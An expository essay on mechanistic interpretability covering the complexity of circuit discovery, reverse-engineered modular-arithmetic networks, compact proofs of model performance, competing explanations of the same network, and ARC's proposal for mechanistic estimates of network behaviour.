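The first two rows apply to yes-or-no versions of the problems, such as whether changing at most k values is enough. Σ₂ᵖ is a class that includes NP and is probably larger, and #P is a class of counting problems. If P ≠ NP, no problem marked as complete has a method that is fast in every case.

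The smallest change that would reverse a decision is close to what the EU Court of Justice suggested telling CK about her credit assessment. If a company used a ReLU network for such assessments, finding that change might be infeasible even for someone who had all the weights. Decision diagrams and linear models each have a hard case in the table, so a model can be easy to interpret for one purpose and hard for another.

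Mechanistic interpretability researchers usually look for circuits. Martina Vilas and colleagues had raised the concern that explanations at the finest level of detail might be computationally infeasible in large models. Federico Adolfi, Vilas and Todd Wareham investigated this in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (2024). They asked, among other questions, whether a network has a circuit of at most k neurons that gives the same output as the full network on a particular input when everything else is deleted. This problem is NP-complete for fully connected ReLU networks, so no method can always solve it quickly unless P = NP. They also found that many circuit problems stay hard even when an approximate answer is enough.

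For the three-neuron network on (3, 5), the smallest such circuit is h2 alone. We can find it by trying all eight sets of neurons, but the number of sets doubles with every neuron added.

Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham showed that some less ambitious problems are easy. For example, a researcher can delete neurons one at a time until the output changes, then put the last one back. The remaining circuit may be much larger than the smallest one that works, but it gives the same output and contains at least one neuron it needs to do so.

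These hardness results all concern the worst case. A typical proof takes a logic puzzle and constructs a network in which finding the right input or circuit would solve the puzzle. Networks trained on real data may be much easier to analyse, as some of the collision-avoidance networks were, but there is no general guarantee. Standard cryptographic assumptions imply that, for some networks, no feasible method can determine the behaviour from the weights.

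Failure to find a shortcut does not prove that none exists. For decades, computer scientists assumed that checking whether any three of n numbers add up to zero takes about n² steps, and that finding the shortest routes between all pairs of n places takes about n³. They used these assumptions to argue that many other problems had no faster solution. In October 2026, Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams refuted both assumptions in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*. They simplified and strengthened a proof produced by an internal model at the AI company Anthropic.

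Their methods reduce one exponent from 2 to 1.9992 and the other from 3 to 2.9995. With a million numbers, the first improvement would save only about 1% of the steps, even ignoring overhead. The result does not affect P ≠ NP, which is a separate assumption.

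## Which small networks have been fully explained, and how was that checked?

Despite these hardness results, researchers have explained some trained networks in detail, mostly small ones that do one well-defined task. The best-known example adds whole numbers *modulo 113*, which means that the count returns to 0 after 112, as a clock starts again after 12.

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer on this task. Given two numbers from 0 to 112, the network scores each of the 113 possible answers, and the one with the highest score counts as its answer. They trained it on 30% of the possible pairs. It first memorised those pairs, and started getting nearly all the others right only much later in training.

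There are only 12,769 pairs of inputs, so a computer can easily record a complete trace for every one. Those traces would confirm that the network adds correctly, but someone would still have to work out how it does so.

### Adding by turning a dial

The network turns each number into an angle, adds the angles, and gives the highest score to the answer whose angle matches the total. On a 12-hour clock, each hour is 30°, so 9 becomes 270° and 5 becomes 150°. They add up to 420°, which is a full turn plus 60°, and 60° is 2 o'clock.

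The network represents an angle by its cosine and sine, so it needs two identities from trigonometry to add angles A and B:

cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B
sin(A + B) = sin A cos B + cos A sin B

For 270° and 150°, these two identities give a cosine of 0.5 and a sine of about 0.87, which are the cosine and sine of 60°. A third identity gives each candidate answer a score equal to the cosine of the difference between its angle and the total. On the clock, 2 scores 1, its neighbours 1 and 3 score about 0.87, and 8, on the opposite side, scores −1.

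A lead of 0.13 is small, and with 113 positions on the clock it would be less than 0.002. The network solves this by using several clocks whose hands turn at different speeds and adding their scores. If we add a second clock whose hand moves 150° per hour, the answer 2 scores 1 on this clock as well, but 1 and 3 score −0.87, so their totals fall to zero. The next-highest answers are now 12 and 4, which each total 1, compared with 2 for the right answer.

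The network that Nanda and colleagues studied most closely uses five dials. Adding 1 to a number turns the dials by 14/113, 35/113, 41/113, 42/113 and 52/113 of a full turn. The numerators of these fractions are the network's *key frequencies*.

### Evidence from weights, activations and ablations

Nanda and colleagues first looked for these frequencies in the weights using a Fourier transform, which rewrites a list of numbers as a sum of waves. The weights that convert each input number into activations could have contained 56 different frequencies, but only six were strongly present, and the network made significant use of only five. The weights that lead from the layer's 512 neurons to the 113 scores consist almost entirely of ten patterns, a cosine and a sine for each key frequency. These patterns leave out less than 0.55% of the total size of those weights.

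The activations matched the trigonometry too. For the first key frequency, the combination of neurons that should represent cos(A + B) came out as roughly

44.6 cos A cos B − 43.6 sin A sin B,

which is close to a multiple of the identity. For each of the ten patterns, the identity accounted for more than 90% of the variation in the activations.

Regular patterns can be by-products, as the rhythms in the 6502 chip were, so Nanda and colleagues also tested the algorithm with ablations. Deleting any one of the key frequencies from the scores made the network much worse, while deleting everything except the key frequencies reduced its loss, a measure of its error, by 70%. They also replaced 433 of the 512 neurons with simple formulas in sines and cosines without changing the accuracy. Removing the ten patterns from the neurons' output made the network do worse than if it had given every answer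 the same probability.

The ablation results are unusually strong evidence for the algorithm, because they could easily have contradicted it. But the cleaned-up network performs better than the original, so the two are not quite the same. The algorithm accounts for 95% of the variation in the scores, and the rest appears to make performance slightly worse.

Knowing the algorithm also let Nanda and colleagues detect that it was forming well before it affected the network's answers to new pairs. They tested versions of the network from earlier in training, using only the key frequencies. Between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes through the training data, the restricted network began to improve, while the full network's error on new pairs hardly changed.

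### How the neurons do the trigonometry

Nanda and colleagues said they had fully reverse-engineered the algorithm. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues objected in *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) that this work had treated the layer of 512 neurons as a black box. Nanda and colleagues knew the layer's inputs and outputs, but not how the neurons computed one from the other. This is a real gap, because the trigonometric identities used in the algorithm involve multiplication, and a ReLU neuron cannot multiply one input by another.

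Yip and colleagues filled the gap for a related family of networks that add modulo 59. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) describes how networks can learn different mechanisms for the same sum depending on how researchers train them. The networks in this family start by averaging: they treat the two inputs as points on a circle and find the point halfway between them. On the clock, the point halfway between 9 and 5 is at 210°, half the sum of their angles, 420°. The neurons then only have to double the angle.

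Each neuron has an angle of its own, φ, built into its incoming weights, and its outgoing weights contain almost exactly twice that angle. If s is the halfway direction and γ is the angle of a candidate answer, the neuron adds about

ReLU(cos(s + φ)) × cos(γ + 2φ)

to that answer's score. The neurons' own angles are spread fairly evenly around the circle. Adding up their contributions is therefore like estimating the area under a curve by filling it with thin rectangles, one per neuron, a method called *numerical integration*. With infinitely many neurons, the area would be exactly

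(2/3) × cos(2s − γ),

which is largest when γ is twice s. On the clock, twice 210° is 420°, so the winner is again 2 o'clock. In the network that Yip and colleagues examined most closely, the neurons' total was within 3% to 5% of the exact area, on average.

Averaging gives no direction when the two inputs are opposite each other on the clock. The point halfway between 9 and 3, for example, is the centre. Yip and colleagues found that the neurons also contain a much weaker wave at twice their main frequency, which strengthens the right answer when the inputs are nearly opposite. An analyst who kept only each neuron's main frequency would have discarded this wave as noise.

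The explanation does not fit every network equally well. Yip and colleagues trained 151 networks from different random starts. In 100 of them, the main frequency of every neuron's incoming weights matched that of its outgoing weights. They did not test the network that adds modulo 113, in which attention works differently. Even so, *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) describes modular addition as fully reverse-engineered.

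*The Discrete-Log Clock* is about networks that multiply modulo a prime number. Earlier researchers had found nearly all frequencies mixed together in such networks, which suggested a messier algorithm. The mixture came from listing the numbers in their usual order, and researchers needed number theory to find an order that reveals the structure in the weights. Modulo 7, for example, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so 2 × 6 is 3⁵, which is 5. Multiplying the numbers only requires adding the exponents. When the numbers are listed in order of their exponents, the weights contain just a few frequencies, and the network is adding on a dial again.

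### Curve detectors built by hand

Researchers know the correct answer to every modular arithmetic problem, but they have no complete list of answers for image recognition, so they need other ways to check an explanation of a network that recognises images. The most thorough early attempt focused on ten neurons in InceptionV1, each of which responds to curves at a different orientation.

Even labelling these neurons "curve detectors" took a lot of evidence. Many of the images that most excite one of them are of clocks, so someone who looked only at those might have called it a clock detector. In *Curve Detectors*, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) therefore sorted more than 800 images by hand, without seeing how strongly the neuron responded to each. The strong responses were mostly to curves at the right orientation, and simple drawings of curves excited the neuron by up to 24 standard deviations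 above its average. But images with clear or imperfect curves accounted for only about 55% of its total activity. The researchers attributed the rest to labelling mistakes and noisy images, and some of the images they had marked as having no curve did contain faint ones.

*Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) lists seven arguments that certain neurons in InceptionV1 detect curves. The last is that someone who understands how the neurons work can build new ones. *Curve Circuits* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2021) reports that one of the researchers did this, choosing weights for a new network based on the team's understanding of the circuit, without copying the trained values. The team then showed artificial curves to both networks. Across a range of sizes and orientations, the hand-made neurons responded much like the trained ones, though they handled varied colours and textures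 less well.

Rebuilding is a stronger test than labelling because a label describes only when a neuron responds. A person can correctly label a neuron a "curve detector" without knowing how any neuron could detect a curve. To build one, they have to choose a value for every weight, and if they have misunderstood a step, the new network is likely to fail. Researchers can also check how well the copy predicts the original's responses to curves they didn't use to work out the explanation.

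A working copy shows that an algorithm can perform the task, but the original network may use a different one. ARC, for instance, built a network by hand that outperforms the 432-weight network it has failed to understand, but could not match most of the trained neurons to the hand-built ones. The evidence for the curve detectors is stronger because Olah and colleagues could read a curve-detecting algorithm directly from the original weights, though they acknowledge that they did not understand the role of many smaller weights.

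### Proofs shorter than checking every input

A proof can cover every possible input, while comparing a copy with the original covers only the inputs researchers try. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Gross, Agrawal and colleagues tested whether understanding a network makes such proofs shorter. They trained 151 small transformers to return the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. On average, the networks were right 99.92% of the time.

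The researchers already had a rough explanation. The attention step gives each number about 3.4 times as much weight as the next lower number, so 50 gets about 40 times as much weight as 47. The network then copies the number with the most weight.

The most direct way to prove a network's accuracy is to run it on all 64⁴ = 16,777,216 possible lists. This proof, made of complete traces, gives the exact accuracy and requires no understanding of the network, but its length grows with the number of possible inputs. Gross and colleagues chose lists of four numbers because they could not feasibly check longer lists this way.

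A *compact proof* replaces most of these runs with reasoning. It combines a mathematical argument that a checking program cannot overstate a network's accuracy with a record of running that program on the network's weights. This record is also a trace, but of a different and much shorter computation.

One such program uses the fact that attention takes a weighted average, so if the network is right on certain simple lists, it must also be right on the lists that mix them. To cover the list 12, 30, 50, 7, for example, the program checks lists with the same largest and last numbers but only one other value, such as 12, 12, 50, 7 and 30, 30, 50, 7. That leaves roughly 64³ cases instead of 64⁴. An even shorter program uses the explanation of attention, which is that numbers far below the largest get very little weight. The program can therefore treat those numbers as a group and assume the worst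 case for them.

| Method | Approximate number of operations | Guaranteed accuracy (average) |
|---|---|---|
| Run every list | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check only lists with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also group the numbers far below the largest | 2 million | 70.2% |

Gross and colleagues tried 102 proof strategies and found that shorter proofs needed more understanding of the network and usually guaranteed less accuracy. The guarantees were lower because the researchers had to assume that the unexplained parts of the network took whatever values would reduce accuracy the most, whereas an ordinary ablation deletes those parts. The networks were right 99.92% of the time, but a two-million-step proof could guarantee only 70.2% accuracy.

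The guarantees depended on the quality of the explanation as well as the length of the proof. Some proof strategies assumed that attention depended only on the size of each number. Among proofs of similar length, these gave better guarantees for networks in which that assumption was closer to being true. The parts of the proof that Gross and colleagues could not shorten also seemed to cover the parts of the network they did not understand. For example, they knew that the network copied the number it attended to, but not how its weights did so, so they had to calculate that part in full.

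As *Evaluating Explanations* points out, this makes compact proofs a useful test of explanations in general, because a proof's length reflects how simple an explanation is and its bound reflects how accurate it is. A guarantee based on a false explanation is still true, but weak. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) applied the test to networks that combine elements of a mathematical group, a task that includes modular addition. The checking program for one published explanation could not guarantee any useful level of accuracy. This is evidence against the explanation, but it isn't conclusive, since a better program based on the same explanation might have guaranteed more.

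### Small errors that add up

The worst-case assumptions become a serious problem when a calculation has several steps. The attention pattern in these networks depends on the product of four grids of weights. Gross and colleagues could replace that product with a much simpler grid and lose very little. But when they simplified each grid separately and assumed the errors combined in the worst possible way, the error they had to allow for was orders of magnitude larger than the real one, and the proof guaranteed almost nothing. Similarly, if four numbers could each be up to 10% too large, a worst-case calculation has to allow for their product being 46% too large, even if the errors mostly cancel in practice.

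Showing that the errors cancelled would have required multiplying the grids in full, which the researchers were trying to avoid. They suspect that there is often no short reason why such errors cancel, at least not one a person could understand. If so, a network could have a good short explanation but no short proof that the explanation is good. They suggest that researchers might settle for estimates of what typically happens, without a guarantee.

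Yip and colleagues ran into the same difficulty with numerical integration. They could bound the neurons' error without running the network on every input, but the bounds they proved were 48% to 70%, while the true errors were 3% to 5%. The errors partly cancel where the rectangles are too crowded in one place and too sparse next to it, but the researchers knew of no quick way to calculate by how much.

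### Guarantees for larger networks

Gross and colleagues wrote their proofs by hand for one task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) proposes a way to automate this work using a *crosscoder*, a second network that learns to describe activations in many layers as combinations of features. The paper tested crosscoders on a 33-million-weight language model that writes children's stories. The method gives a meaningful bound within some single layers but not for the whole model, because each layer can magnify the previous layer's errors.

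Part of the error arises when several features affect the same neuron at once. In an ordinary crosscoder, the strongest feature at a neuron accounted for only about 30% of the features' combined effect. Training the crosscoder differently raised this share to 60%, with almost no loss of accuracy in describing the activations. The higher share should make shorter proofs easier to find, but the change did not produce a useful bound for the whole model.

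Other researchers have obtained guarantees for narrower claims. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, look for circuits in image networks whose outputs provably stay close to the full network's for every small change to a chosen set of images. Their method gives the circuit and the full network the same input, and a verification program tries to prove that the two outputs stay within a set distance of each other. Circuits checked only on sample images could stop matching the network after tiny changes to those images.

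Hadad and colleagues also show that a circuit can be larger than it needs to be even when deleting any single part would change its output. If two parts cancel each other out, for example, deleting either one changes the output, but deleting both does not.

*The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) extends this kind of guarantee to language models. Researchers often explain a layer of a language model by training a simpler stand-in for it and interpreting the stand-in. For GPT-2, Ladner and Althoff proved upper limits on how far the two can differ when words in a sentence are replaced with synonyms, and they searched for inputs that made the difference as large as possible. Both the proven limits and the largest differences they found rose in later layers, so the growing mismatch is not just a weakness of the proof method. Retraining one stand-in with the proof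 in mind lowered its proven limit by about 90%. Verification programs cannot yet handle a whole language model, so these limits apply to one layer at a time.

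## Can one trace support several incompatible explanations?

Researchers can disagree about how a network works even when they all have its complete trace. In several disputes, teams have studied the same task, and sometimes the same weights, and reported different algorithms.

### The clock and the pizza

In the standard account of modular addition, a network adds angles on several dials. Zhong, Liu and colleagues called this algorithm the clock in *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) and reported that closely related networks use a different one. They trained one-layer transformers to add modulo 59, some with ordinary attention and others with attention fixed so that it always gave the two inputs equal weight.

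The networks with fixed attention used an algorithm called the pizza, the averaging method that Yip and colleagues later examined neuron by neuron. It starts from the point halfway between the two inputs. On a 12-hour clock, 8 + 6, 9 + 5 and 11 + 3 all make 2, and their halfway points lie on a single line through the centre. Every possible answer has its own line. The network has to find the line nearest to the halfway point, much like finding which slice of a pizza an olive is on.

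Both algorithms give the right answer, but we can tell which one a network uses from its scores. With the clock, a dial gives the right answer the same score whatever the inputs are, whereas with the pizza that score falls as the inputs move apart, because the point halfway between them moves towards the centre. The pizza score is 0.87 for 8 + 6, 0.5 for 9 + 5 and zero for 10 + 4. When Zhong and colleagues reduced a fixed-attention network to a single dial, the pizza formula accounted for about 99% of the variation in its scores, and the clock formula for about 75%.

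They also measured how an answer's score changes when one input's position on the dials shifts slightly. The pizza uses only the average of the two positions, so shifting either input should have the same effect. The clock multiplies the positions together, so the effects should usually differ. On a scale where 1 means the two effects always match in direction, the fixed-attention network scored 0.99 and the ordinary one 0.33.

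As the researchers gradually strengthened attention, networks switched quite sharply from the pizza algorithm to the clock algorithm. But only about a third of the one-layer networks that learned the task met the criterion for arranging numbers in circles, and the researchers left the algorithms of the rest for later study.

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) conclude in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations* that the clock is possible in theory but does not arise naturally in training. They downloaded one trained network of each kind, clock and pizza, and analysed together all the neurons that work at the same frequency, where earlier researchers had looked at neurons one by one. In the supposed clock network, the sums arriving at these neurons filled a disc, as they did in the pizza network. If attention had already added the angles, the sums would have formed a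 circle with an empty middle. The neurons in both networks also responded most strongly when the two inputs were close together, which Zhong and colleagues had treated as the distinguishing feature of the pizza.

This is strong evidence about what reaches the neurons, but the earlier measurements still distinguish the two networks. Whether they use one algorithm or two depends partly on how much detail we count as part of an algorithm. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, which several of the same researchers had published a few months earlier, described clocks and pizzas as "very different" circuits but also as versions of one more abstract algorithm. In that algorithm, each dial narrows the answer down to a group of candidates, and the network picks the candidate that fits all the dials.

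### Representations or cosets?

A similar dispute arose over networks that combine rearrangements. There are 120 ways to rearrange five objects. Researchers trained a network to take two of these rearrangements and output the single one that has the same effect as doing both in turn.

In 2023, Bilal Chughtai and colleagues proposed that such a network turns each rearrangement into a grid of numbers, called a representation, and multiplies the grids. Dashiell Stander and colleagues later proposed that neurons in the same kind of network sort rearrangements into sets called cosets, such as all those that move the second object to the fourth place. A neuron is inactive when the answer is in its set, and otherwise raises the scores of answers outside the set. *Evaluating Explanations* calls the two mechanisms "mutually inconsistent".

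Wilson Wu and colleagues reconciled the two explanations in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, after finding structure that both teams had missed. The grids shuffle a small set of points among themselves, such as five evenly spaced points on a sphere in four dimensions. Each neuron's weights come from a pair of these points, so they fit a single representation and stay constant within certain cosets. Both teams had described individual neurons correctly, but neither had worked out how the neurons combine to produce the answer.

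Compact proofs gave the best evidence for the new account. Proofs based on cosets guaranteed nothing useful. Proofs based on the new account took about a third as long as checking every input, and they guaranteed nearly 100% accuracy for roughly half of the 100 networks that Wu's team trained. They guaranteed nothing for the other half, but Wu's team inspected those networks and found that many did depart from the account.

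Stander's team tested the coset account with a series of interventions, and the results were compatible with it. Wu and colleagues repeated the interventions on a network for which the coset account could not be true, and the results were again compatible with it. The interventions therefore did not settle whether the account was correct, because passing a test is good evidence for an explanation only if a false explanation would probably have failed.

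The new account also explains why these networks learn one four-dimensional representation much more often than another. The more common one shuffles 5 points and needs 25 neurons, one for each ordered pair of points. The rarer one needs at least 10 points, and so at least 100 neurons.

### Matching a network to an algorithm

Causal abstraction is a formal account of when a network carries out a given algorithm. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) presents it as a way to avoid "just-so" stories unrelated to a network's internal workings. A researcher first proposes which part of the network corresponds to each step of the algorithm. They then change a step and the corresponding part in the same way, and check whether the network's output still matches the algorithm's.

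The usual change is an *interchange intervention*, which takes a value from one run and inserts it into another. Suppose we think the three-neuron network computes ReLU(a − b) + b, and h1 holds the first term. We run the network on (3, 5) but give h1 the value 5, which it had on (7, 2). If we are right, the output should be 5 + 5 = 10, and the network does output 10.

The rival explanation is that the network computes half of a + b + |a − b| and that h1 holds |a − b|. On (7, 2), |a − b| is also 5, so the formula predicts half of 8 + 5, or 6.5. The network outputs 10, so the rival explanation fails, although its formula gives the right answer on every ordinary input.

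*Interchange intervention accuracy* is the share of these swaps on which the network and the algorithm agree. Scoring 100% is harder than getting the outputs right, but more than one algorithm can do it.

### Thousands of explanations for a tiny network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, counted how many explanations pass the field's own tests. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. Several algorithms can do this. One checks that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1. Another checks whether only the first input is 1 and whether only the second is, and outputs 1 if either is true.

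The researchers tried two common strategies. In one, they looked for circuits that give the right answers when the rest of the network is removed, then worked out which logical operation each neuron in the circuit could be performing. In the other, they started from an algorithm and searched the network for places where the algorithm scores 100% on interchange interventions. They chose a network small enough to try every possible circuit.

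| What might not be unique | Result for one XOR network |
|---|---|
| The circuit that produces the behaviour | 85 circuits with perfect accuracy |
| The interpretation of a circuit | About 536 per circuit, on average |
| The algorithm that matches the network | Both of the algorithms they tested matched perfectly |
| The place in the network that an algorithm matches | 159 perfect matches for the two algorithms together |

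That makes more than 45,000 explanations, most incompatible with one another. When Méloux and colleagues increased the size of the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and none of their networks had only one.

XOR allows rival explanations unusually easily because it has only four possible inputs (apart from some added noise), so an explanation has to fit very few cases. When the researchers trained a network to compute several logical functions at once, the number of explanations fell, but adding more than four functions did not noticeably reduce it further. Rival explanations also occur in larger networks. In one that the researchers trained to tell handwritten 0s from 1s, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 working circuits.

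Redundancy is one source of rival circuits, and *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives a minimal example. A network copies its input, which is 0 or 1, to two neurons, A and B, and outputs 1 if either of them is 1. The network still works if we delete either neuron, so whichever one remains looks like the whole circuit. Preferring the smaller circuit doesn't help us choose between them, because they are the same size.

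We can distinguish these explanations with a different intervention. If we set A to 1 when the input is 0, the full network outputs 1, but anyone who believes that B is the whole circuit will predict 0. Only the explanation that includes both neurons correctly predicts the output in all such cases. Here we could also have worked this out from the weights. In a large network, researchers don't know in advance which interventions will distinguish the candidate explanations.

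### Can any network match any algorithm?

A step in an algorithm can correspond to a combination of neurons rather than a single one. Researchers often use an *alignment map*, a function that recombines a layer's activations into new quantities, and match those quantities to the algorithm's steps. Most alignment maps are linear, meaning each new quantity is a weighted sum of activations.

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proved that if there is no limit on how complicated the map between a network and an algorithm can be, any algorithm that solves a task can be a perfect match for any network that solves it. One of the proof's most important conditions is that no layer loses information about the input, so the activations identify the input. Roughly, a complicated enough map can then recover the input, compute what the algorithm would output, and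 set activations that make the network produce that output, which means that the map carries out the algorithm that the explanation attributes to the network.

The three-neuron network does not meet this condition. The inputs (3, 5) and (1, 5) both give activations of 0, 5 and 0, although |a − b| is 2 for the first and 4 for the second. No map can recover |a − b| from those three neurons, so we can rule out the rival formula there. Sutter and colleagues think language models come close to meeting the condition in practice.

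They tested the idea on language models from the Pythia family with 31 million to 410 million weights. In the task, a sentence introduces two people, such as Juana and Kristi, and then says that Kristi gives something to someone. The model should continue with "Juana". The candidate algorithm has one internal step, which records the order in which the names appear.

With a complicated map, this algorithm scored 100% on models whose weights were still random. It also matched small trained models that had never learned the task, though less well. With a linear map, by contrast, its score on the 410-million-weight model rose during training roughly as the model learned the task.

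Hilary Putnam raised a similar problem in 1988, when he argued that every ordinary object carries out every computation of a certain simple kind. A rock, for example, passes through a long series of slightly different physical states. If we label the first state "step 1" of some program, the next "step 2", and so on, the rock goes through the program's steps in order.

David Chalmers replied in 1996 that this labelling covers only what the rock happened to do. An object carries out a computation only if it would also have gone through the right steps had it started differently. He added that separate parts of a complex computation must correspond to separate parts of the object.

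Without the weights, we could use Putnam's trick to label the activations from a single run with the steps of any algorithm that gives the same output. The weights rule out many of these labellings because they determine what the network would have done on other inputs and under interventions. But the theorem about alignment maps shows that meeting Chalmers's first requirement is not enough. An unrestricted map can mix all the neurons in a layer together, so the algorithm's separate steps need not correspond to separate parts of the network.

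### Explanations of untrained networks

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis found areas of its brain that seemed to respond, because the researchers had run many statistical tests and deliberately not corrected for the number of tests. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* collects similar results from interpretability, where many popular methods have produced plausible explanations of networks with random weights.

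One such method is a *probe*, a simple model trained to predict some property from a network's activations. The paper tested probes on BERT, an older language model, using film reviews. At every layer, a probe could tell positive from negative reviews much better than chance. But the result was not statistically distinguishable at any layer from the results of probes on 100 copies of BERT with random weights.

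Probes can succeed on random networks because the words already carry a lot of information, and some of it survives a pass through random layers. A probe's success is therefore weak evidence that the network computed the property, though this doesn't show that BERT has learned nothing about sentiment.

The same comparison can also support a finding. Probes that read the latitude and longitude of places from a small Pythia model did clearly better on its last layers than on random ones. But the model's representations of the place names already accounted for about 45% of the variation in location before any layer had processed them.

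*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes that researchers treat explanations as statistical estimates. They should first declare which questions an explanation must answer, what form it may take, and how they will measure its errors. Once they have made these choices, they can determine objectively which explanation does best. They should then report the remaining errors, how much the result varies with the data and settings, and how it compares with results from suitable random networks. If several explanations do equally well, they should report all of them.

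Reporting all of them matters because the comparison with random networks can't distinguish between two explanations that both pass it. In the network with two copies of the input, it still wouldn't favour either "A is the circuit" or "B is the circuit".

### Which explanation should we keep?

The simplest reply to the theorem about alignment maps is to allow only linear ones. Sutter and colleagues recommend this when there is reason to think that a network stores the relevant features linearly. They found it suggestive that the linear map's score tracked the model's learning, but they could not formally justify treating this as evidence. Other researchers have found features that networks do not store linearly. Allowing only linear maps therefore assumes that the network stores the relevant features linearly, and that assumption needs separate evidence.

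Testing whether a match generalises seems more promising. When Sutter and colleagues trained a complicated map on sentences with one set of names and tested it on sentences with different names, it scored low. An account of how a model keeps track of who gave what to whom ought to work for any name. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025), Atticus Geiger, Jacqueline Harding and Thomas Icard use causal abstraction to explain what it takes for a system to carry out a computation. They too argue for studying this question in connection with generalisation and prediction.

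However, the new cases have to be different enough, because the same complicated maps had scored well on new sentences with familiar names, including in models with random weights.

Méloux and colleagues also consider accepting several explanations, as long as each one predicts the network's behaviour and helps people control it. Physicists similarly accept both Lagrangian and Hamiltonian mechanics, which describe the world in different terms but make the same predictions. If two explanations of a network agreed about every input and every intervention, it would be hard to say why it mattered which one we chose.

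Usually, though, the explanations agree only on the cases that someone has tested. In the network with two copies of the input, a person who thought that A was the whole circuit might delete A to stop the behaviour, but the behaviour would continue. Their explanation would reproduce the network's outputs but would not help them control it. It is therefore reasonable to accept several explanations when they serve different purposes, or when someone has shown that they are equivalent, but if they have only done equally well on one set of tests, researchers have a reason to look for a harder test.

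Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, warn against confusing evidence that a part matters with evidence of what it does. When scientists temporarily silence one brain region in zebra finches, the birds' singing suffers at once, but after permanent damage to the same region the birds recover. The immediate effect comes partly from disturbing other regions downstream. Language models can also partly compensate when a researcher deletes a component, so the size of the effect is a poor guide to what the component does. Hu and colleagues suggest stating exactly what operation a part is supposed to perform, then predicting which other values should change under an intervention and which should stay the same. Rival explanations are less likely to share such specific predictions.

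They also suggest looking for what stays the same across networks and training runs, since the right level of description may not be the one a researcher started with. The disc in the modular addition networks is a good candidate, because it appeared both in the network that Zhong and colleagues had called a clock and in the one they had called a pizza.

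## Can understanding of a network be measured?

Rival explanations would be easier to judge if researchers could score them. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), an AI safety nonprofit, has proposed a way to do this. For a network trained to keep its loss low, ARC counts any estimate of the loss deduced from the network's structure as an explanation, and calls it a *mechanistic estimate*. The estimate can also be of the network's accuracy, or of how often it does something dangerous.

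### Deduced and sampled estimates

Suppose we draw the three-neuron network's inputs, a and b, independently from a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve) with mean 0 and variance 1, and want to know the network's average output. The usual method is to run the network on many random pairs and average the outputs. The result is typically off by about 0.08 with 100 runs and by about 0.008 with 10,000 runs.

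We can also deduce the network's average output from the weights, without running it. The difference a − b follows a bell curve with variance 2, and a standard formula gives the average of its positive part, h1, as 1/√π, or about 0.564. The averages of h2 and h3 are both about 0.399, and the output adds one and subtracts the other, so they cancel. The network's average output is therefore about 0.564.

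ARC does not count the sampled average as an explanation, however accurate it is. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) argues that sampling shows there must be a reason for the result but doesn't reveal what it is. Suppose a network has 2ⁿ possible inputs, a rough analysis of its structure suggests an average output of 0, and a check of 100 inputs gives an output of 1 every time. Sampling would give an estimate of about 1. A mechanistic estimator has to answer 100/2ⁿ, because it has no structural reason to change its estimate for the inputs it didn't check. If the output is always 1, ARC expects there to be a short explanation, and the estimator can answer 1 once it has that explanation.

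ARC adopts this rule because it worries about networks that pass every test but behave badly in some rare situation. The rule seems unreasonable for ordinary statistics, where random samples are a reliable guide.

There is still no formal definition of "mechanistic". One ARC researcher, writing in a personal capacity in 2026, gives the working rule that one should never assume unseen behaviour resembles observed behaviour. The rule applies to the network's parts as well as to the whole, so a correlation between two neurons in 100 runs does not count as evidence that they are correlated in general. An estimator may choose at random which cases to check, as long as it draws no conclusions about the others.

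### Explanations written for an algorithm

ARC doesn't expect people to read these explanations. It imagines that they would be written in a formal language and could be as long and incomprehensible as the network's list of weights. An algorithm would use the explanation to produce the estimate.

Suppose a network causes a catastrophe only when three conditions hold together, and each holds for one input in a million. An explanation that correctly identifies the conditions as independent would let such an algorithm multiply their probabilities and estimate the probability of a catastrophe as 10⁻¹⁸. Measuring the three probabilities separately takes about 3 million samples, whereas observing the catastrophe itself would take about 10¹⁸.

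An explanation as long as the weights would not compress them, so it would not count as understanding on Wilkenfeld's account. It could still allow predictions to be made with far less computation, which the weights alone do not. ARC acknowledges that its goal differs from that of most researchers in the field, and describes its approach as "ambitious" and "mechanistic", but perhaps not "interpretability".

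### Competing with random sampling

ARC's first measure of an estimate is its squared error for a given amount of computation. Random sampling is the baseline. If we average N runs, the expected squared error is the variance of the output divided by N, so ten times as much computation gives a tenth of the squared error.

ARC conjectures that mechanistic estimates can always do at least this well, and calls the conjecture the *matching sampling principle*. Let M be a network design, θ its weights, π an explanation and ε a tolerance for error. The network's input has two parts, a context c and a remainder x. The principle holds that for every M there is an estimator G such that, for all weights θ, there is an explanation π, no longer than a constant multiple of the length of θ, with which G meets three conditions for every ε > 0:

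1. G takes at most a constant multiple of the time needed to run the network 1/ε² times.
2. Its squared error is no worse than that of 1/ε² random samples, on average over random contexts:
 E_c[(G(θ, π, c, ε) − E_x[M_θ(c, x)])²] ≤ ε² × E_c[Var_x(M_θ(c, x))],
 where E stands for an average and Var for a variance.
3. G is mechanistic.

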